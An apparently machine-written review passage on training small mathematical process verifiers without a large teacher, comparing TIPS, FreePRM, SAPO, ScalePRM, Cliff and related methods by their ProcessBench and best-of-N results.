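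Each training experiment used only one random seed, and a gentler recipe might have improved the solvers. Because none of them improved, only the simulation supports the predicted floor on errors, and the researchers built the verifier's weakness into that simulation. The cascade also trains a solver rather than a verifier. But a distilled verifier trained only on the cases it passed to its teacher would have the same gap in its training data, which would include no corrections of its confident mistakes.

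Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly checking a small sample of delivered answers against known correct ones. The sample has to be random and include answers that the verifier accepted with confidence. If the true error rate were 14%, a sample of 200 answers would estimate it to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to show that an estimate of 3% is wrong.

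## Can a small verifier be trained without a large teacher?

A small verifier can learn from final answers alone, without copying any large model's judgements. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues used this approach to train a 4-billion-parameter model that scored higher on ProcessBench than GenPRM-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. But the model they started from had probably learned to reason from a much larger one, so it is debatable whether the verifier was trained without a large teacher.

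### Rewarding only the verdict

Fan and colleagues call their method TIPS, short for Thinking-Induced Process Supervision. The small model receives a problem and a solution split into steps. It writes out its reasoning as it checks the solution, labels every step 1 or 0, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. The step labels don't affect the reward.

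Training uses GRPO with a simpler advantage, $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$. Suppose the model checks Tim's cable problem eight times and correctly rejects the answer of 42 dollars in five of them. The mean reward is 0.625, so those five responses get an advantage of +0.375 and the other three get −0.625. The advantage applies to every token in a response, so training also reinforces the step labels that come with a correct verdict.

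This should work if, over many solutions, sound checks reach the right verdict more often than careless ones. A verifier that takes the word "each" into account will nearly always reject 42, while one that skims step 2 will often accept it. However, a check that reaches the right verdict by luck earns the same reward. If the verifier wrongly faults the valid subtraction in step 4 in one of the five rejections, training makes that mistake more likely too.

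Fan and colleagues trained on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set, which they labeled by comparing them with the known answers. They made a single pass through the data, in 100 updates of 32 solutions each.

### What a right verdict reveals about the steps

Fan and colleagues support the method with a result from information theory. Let $Z$ be the written check, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $R$ what the model has already worked out from reading the solution, before it writes anything. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

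$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is how much information the check contains about the steps. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before the model starts writing. The second is the uncertainty its errors leave, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if every step label were known.

Suppose the outcome starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin toss. If the final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the third term is zero. The check must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

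That guarantee is weak because a yes-or-no outcome holds at most 1 bit, while finding the first error in a four-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take up to 2.3 bits. A check could also satisfy the bound without locating the error. For example, it could solve Tim's problem from scratch, get 34 and reject 42, which would show that some step is wrong but not which one. Evidence that TIPS teaches a model to find errors therefore has to come from experiments.

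### Results on ProcessBench

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The "Thinking" version reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers more directly.

| Verifier | Verifier training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | TIPS | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | TIPS | 85.2 |
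| GenPRM-32B, one judgement | Teacher's rationales, filtered | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Consensus-filtered labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 80.3 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

TIPS started from a newer family of models than the older verifiers did, so much of its lead over them may come from better starting models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a larger model in that newer family, beat both GenPRM-32B and the 72-billion-parameter PRM with only a prompt.

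Fan and colleagues also compared training methods on the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A discriminative PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels with SCAN scored 61.7, slightly less than the starting model scored with a prompt alone. ImplicitPRM, which learns step scores from final-answer labels without written reasoning, scored 41.5 with 197,000 examples, while TIPS scored 77.7 with 3,200. But neither SCAN nor ImplicitPRM trains the model to write rationales, and the paper didn't test a Qwen3-4B model trained on a teacher's rationales. Without that test, we can't tell whether TIPS is better than distillation or only better than methods that leave out the reasoning.

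The written reasoning is essential. When Fan and colleagues asked the Instruct model for only labels and a verdict, it started at 47.5 and gained 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points when it wrote out its checks. Its verdicts also became less accurate. Without reasoning, the model gave nearly the same response every time, so the advantages were probably close to zero and it had little to learn from.

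The models' gains in verification probably did not come from simply getting better at mathematics. The Thinking model's accuracy on the AIME 2026 exam barely changed, from 80.0% to 80.8%, while its ProcessBench score rose by 25 points. When Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Instruct model to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8.

A verifier can locate an error correctly and still explain it wrongly. Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined the Instruct version's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error in 47 of them, but its explanation was wrong in 9 of those 47, or about a fifth. Filtering a teacher's rationales by verdict leaves in the same kind of fault, a correct verdict with a wrong explanation.

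The gain on ProcessBench also barely improved best-of-N accuracy. With eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, majority voting averaged 67.8% on five mathematical tests. Using the untrained Thinking model to choose a solution gave 72.8%, and TIPS raised this to 73.3%. The untrained model could probably recognise many right answers by solving the problems itself. It is a far better solver than the generator, which solved 10% of the AIME 2024 problems according to *RL Tango* (2025), an earlier study of outcome-only training. A developer who has the 4-billion-parameter model would probably get better results by having it write the solutions.

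### The teacher behind the starting model

TIPS depends heavily on what the model can do before training. Fan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a related model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the R1-distilled model, verdict accuracy and the ProcessBench score rose together and then levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdict accuracy rose quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined.

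The second model seems to have learned to detect wrong solutions without learning where the errors were, a shortcut that the information bound allows. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, a rule that needs no step labels. They still report an overall improvement for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The Qwen3 models behind the best results probably had a large teacher too. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained the original Qwen3-4B to imitate larger models' responses. The small model then wrote its own responses and learned to match the token probabilities of either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. TIPS used later versions of Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba may have trained differently.

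ThinkPRM and GenPRM also started from models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They then learned to verify from a second large model, whereas TIPS used final answers instead. Here, "without a teacher" means that no large model taught the student to verify, although one had taught it to reason.

*RL Tango* comes closer to removing both teachers. It trains a generator and a verifier together, updating the verifier once for every three generator updates. As in TIPS, the verifier's reward depends on its final verdict and on following the required format. But the verifier starts from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been further trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

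The first attempt failed because the generator was wrong most of the time at the start. If 80 of 100 solutions are wrong, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right 80% of the time, and the verifier soon did that. The researchers fixed this by weighting each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. With 80 wrong solutions and 20 right ones, each right one would count twice as much as each wrong one.

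The finished verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Outcome-only training can therefore work without a reasoning teacher for the verifier, but the result is far below the 77.7 and 85.2 that TIPS achieved. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the starting model. A large model still had some influence, because the generator had first learned to write solutions by imitating Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

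### Copying the final label to every step

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from final answers, but trains a discriminative PRM. It gives every step the label of the whole solution, so all four steps of Tim's solution count as wrong, including the first, which correctly states that cable costs 60 dollars.

To limit the harm from such labels, the student divides its probability among three options: right, wrong and a "buffer" for uncertain steps. If it gives step 1 probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and the label is "wrong", the ordinary loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. Counting the buffer towards the label lowers the loss to −log 0.4, or 0.9, so a mistaken label has less effect. The student could then reduce its loss to zero by putting all its probability in the buffer, so Sun and colleagues count the buffer only at random, with a probability equal to the buffer's own. The last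 step has no buffer and gets three times the weight, because its label is the most reliable.

The method can work because correct steps appear in both right and wrong solutions, so their labels tend to cancel out. Steps with errors appear mostly in wrong solutions.

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 53.0 on ProcessBench after learning from the Math-Shepherd solutions without their Monte Carlo labels. A verifier of the same size that used those labels scored 28.9, while the student trained on human labels scored slightly higher, at 56.5. Most of the improvement came from giving the last step more weight. In tests with a fifth of the data, the score was 28.5 without either refinement, 34.3 with the random buffer, and 49.1 with both.

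The exact score is uncertain because it varied irregularly with the amount of data. The student scored 49.1 with a fifth of the data, 41.7 with two-fifths, and 53.0 with the full set. It is also weak on hard problems, locating only 28% of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions.

### Self-improvement below 2 billion parameters

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, aimed at models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, the sizes closest to T1's. One small model writes solutions, and a copy of it becomes the verifier. The two then improve over three rounds:

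1. The generator writes several solutions to each problem.
2. The verifier scores every step. The largest drop between neighbouring scores marks the suspected first error. With the scores from Tim's solution (0.99, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60), this is step 2.
3. The generator completes the solution from just before that point and from just after it. Whether the completions reach the known answer confirms or corrects the suspicion.
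4. The verifier trains on the corrected labels, and the generator trains to prefer the solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Checking only the suspected error saves a lot of computation. Labelling every step of ten eight-step solutions to each of 10,000 problems would require completions from 800,000 points. In the researchers' measurements, SAPO used a third to a half as much computation as step-by-step labelling.

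The table shows the generators' accuracy on GSM8K. The GRPO column used the known answers as the reward and no trained verifier.

| Model | Imitating the dataset's solutions | GRPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.2% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% | 26.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1% | 44.7% | 49.7% |

SAPO helped all three models, but the verifier contributed little. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues removed it and sorted solutions only by final answer, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for the Qwen model and 1.4 points for the Llama model. After three rounds, the verifier's predicted error location still disagreed with the generator's completions in more than half of the test solutions. SAPO is therefore better evidence that small generators can improve themselves than that they can produce a reliable verifier.

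### Training without known answers

TIPS, FreePRM and SAPO all need problems with known answers. Gadetsky and colleagues did without them by using probabilities that a language model already assigns. They insert a "+" or "−" after each step and measure how likely the model finds each marker. A candidate for the first error gets a score by multiplying the probability of "+" for every earlier step by the probability of "−" for the step itself. (In practice they add the logarithms.)

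Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80 after the four steps of Tim's solution.

| Candidate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Error in step 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Error in step 2 | 0.95 × 0.60 | 57% |
| Error in step 3 | 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.30 | 11% |
| Error in step 4 | 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.20 | 5% |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 | 21% |

The best candidate is step 2. Judging single solutions this way gave an average F1 of only 37 on ProcessBench, so Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together. The model processes each solution after the earlier ones and their proposed markers, which serve as examples. Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to propose error locations that make the whole set plausible. This objective alone favours giving every solution the same label, so they add a penalty when more than about three-quarters of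 the proposals put the error in the first step or find no error.

The trained PRM judges one solution at a time and reached an F1 of 48. Both the PRM and the model that scores its proposals are Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the model is in effect its own teacher. But Sun and colleagues list a higher score, 52.2, for the same model when it writes critiques and takes a majority vote. The unsupervised PRM therefore takes less compute to run than prompting the model this way, but it is not more accurate.

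Its best-of-8 results provide little evidence about the value of labels, because all the verifiers performed alike. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator, it averaged 60.1% on three tests, and nine supervised PRMs averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%.

The method also needs a scoring model that can handle a long text and judge steps sensibly, which rules out many small models. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest using a more capable model for the scoring and a smaller one for the PRM, but that would require a large teacher again.

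#### What a larger labeller adds

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) most clearly measures how much a larger teacher helps when no answers are available. A labeller model checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote across the checks decides the label for each step. One of the checks that agrees with the vote on all steps becomes the training example. Rahman and colleagues tried two labellers, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the student. The table shows the student's F1 on ProcessBench.

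| Labels from | Qwen3-32B as labeller | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as labeller |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| Vote over 16 checks | 67.5 | 65.1 |

In the right-hand column, the student learned from labels produced by its own starting model, yet scored well above the 52.2 that model scored when prompted. Using a larger, newer labeller instead added only 2.1 to 2.4 points, less than voting did. On 75 solutions that the researchers labelled themselves, the 32-billion-parameter model's vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single checks.

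The comparison covers only a teacher about twice the student's size, and a much better teacher might help more. But compared with using a teacher of that size, a developer without access to a large model loses surprisingly little.

Giving the labeller the correct answer also helped, but slightly less than voting did. A student scored 66.4 when trained on labels that Qwen3-32B produced with the answer, 63.9 when the labels came from one check without the answer, and 67.5 when they came from the vote. Rahman and colleagues explain that a labeller with the answer tended to mark flawed steps correct when the final answer was right, and sound steps incorrect when the final answer was wrong.

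### Keeping the large model and dropping the small verifier

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using a large model to find the first mistake in each solution while training a small generator. It does not train a small verifier.

The large model first solves the problem. If its answer matches the known one, it compares the generator's attempts with its own solution. If two of eight attempts are right, ordinary GRPO gives every token in a wrong attempt an advantage of −0.58. Cliff instead gives 0 to the tokens before the first mistake, then shifts all the values so that they average zero. The correct first step in Tim's solution would therefore receive a smaller penalty than the three steps that follow.

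With Qwen3-4B as the generator, ordinary GRPO averaged 61.7% on four mathematical tests. Cliff reached 64.6% with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and 65.7% with a leading model that Han and colleagues don't name. When that leading model only judged whole solutions, the average was 62.4%, so most of the benefit came from locating the mistake.

The large models judged well mainly because they had a correct reference solution to compare with. Han and colleagues tested the models on 100 solutions, half of them correct, and varied the reference solution.

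| Judge | Verdicts right with a correct reference | Verdicts right with a wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 51% |
| Leading model | 92% | 81% |

Gemma 3 did no better than chance when given a wrong reference, so a teacher that can't solve a problem may produce bad labels for it. When Han and colleagues stopped checking the teachers' own solutions, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.7% with Qwen3-32B and from 65.7% to 64.9% with the leading model.

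### What a teacher still offers

A teacher can give a student the ability to check solutions, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. Before distillation, ThinkPRM's smallest student often gave no usable verdict, so rewarding correct verdicts would have had little to reinforce. Training on the teacher's rationales largely fixed this and taught the student to lay out its checks so that a person or a program could read each verdict.

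This suggests distilling first and applying reinforcement learning afterwards. R-PRM did something similar, following distillation with training on pairs of good and bad analyses. OPV also combined imitation with reinforcement learning, but it is larger and relied on expert labels. No published study seems to have trained a small mathematical verifier on a teacher's rationales and then applied outcome-only reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues mention adding distilled reasoning to TIPS only as future work.

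The limited evidence on the reverse order conflicts. It concerns EurusPRM, a verifier from the same research as PRIME, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes as deriving step rewards from outcome labels. The first version of EurusPRM learned from outcome labels, and the second added labels from a stronger model. Fan and colleagues list ProcessBench scores of 34.5 and 46.6 for the two versions, a gain of about 12 points. Sun and colleagues list 31.2 and 31.3, almost no gain. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

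Teachers matter most where final answers are missing or uninformative. TIPS rewards only the prediction about the final answer, so it gives no reward for noticing a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer. It can't be used on proofs, because they have no answer to predict. ScalePRM's voting could in principle supply labels in both cases, but Rahman and colleagues tested it on problems whose solutions end in an answer. For proofs, the evidence so far favours human graders or a large model that agrees with them.
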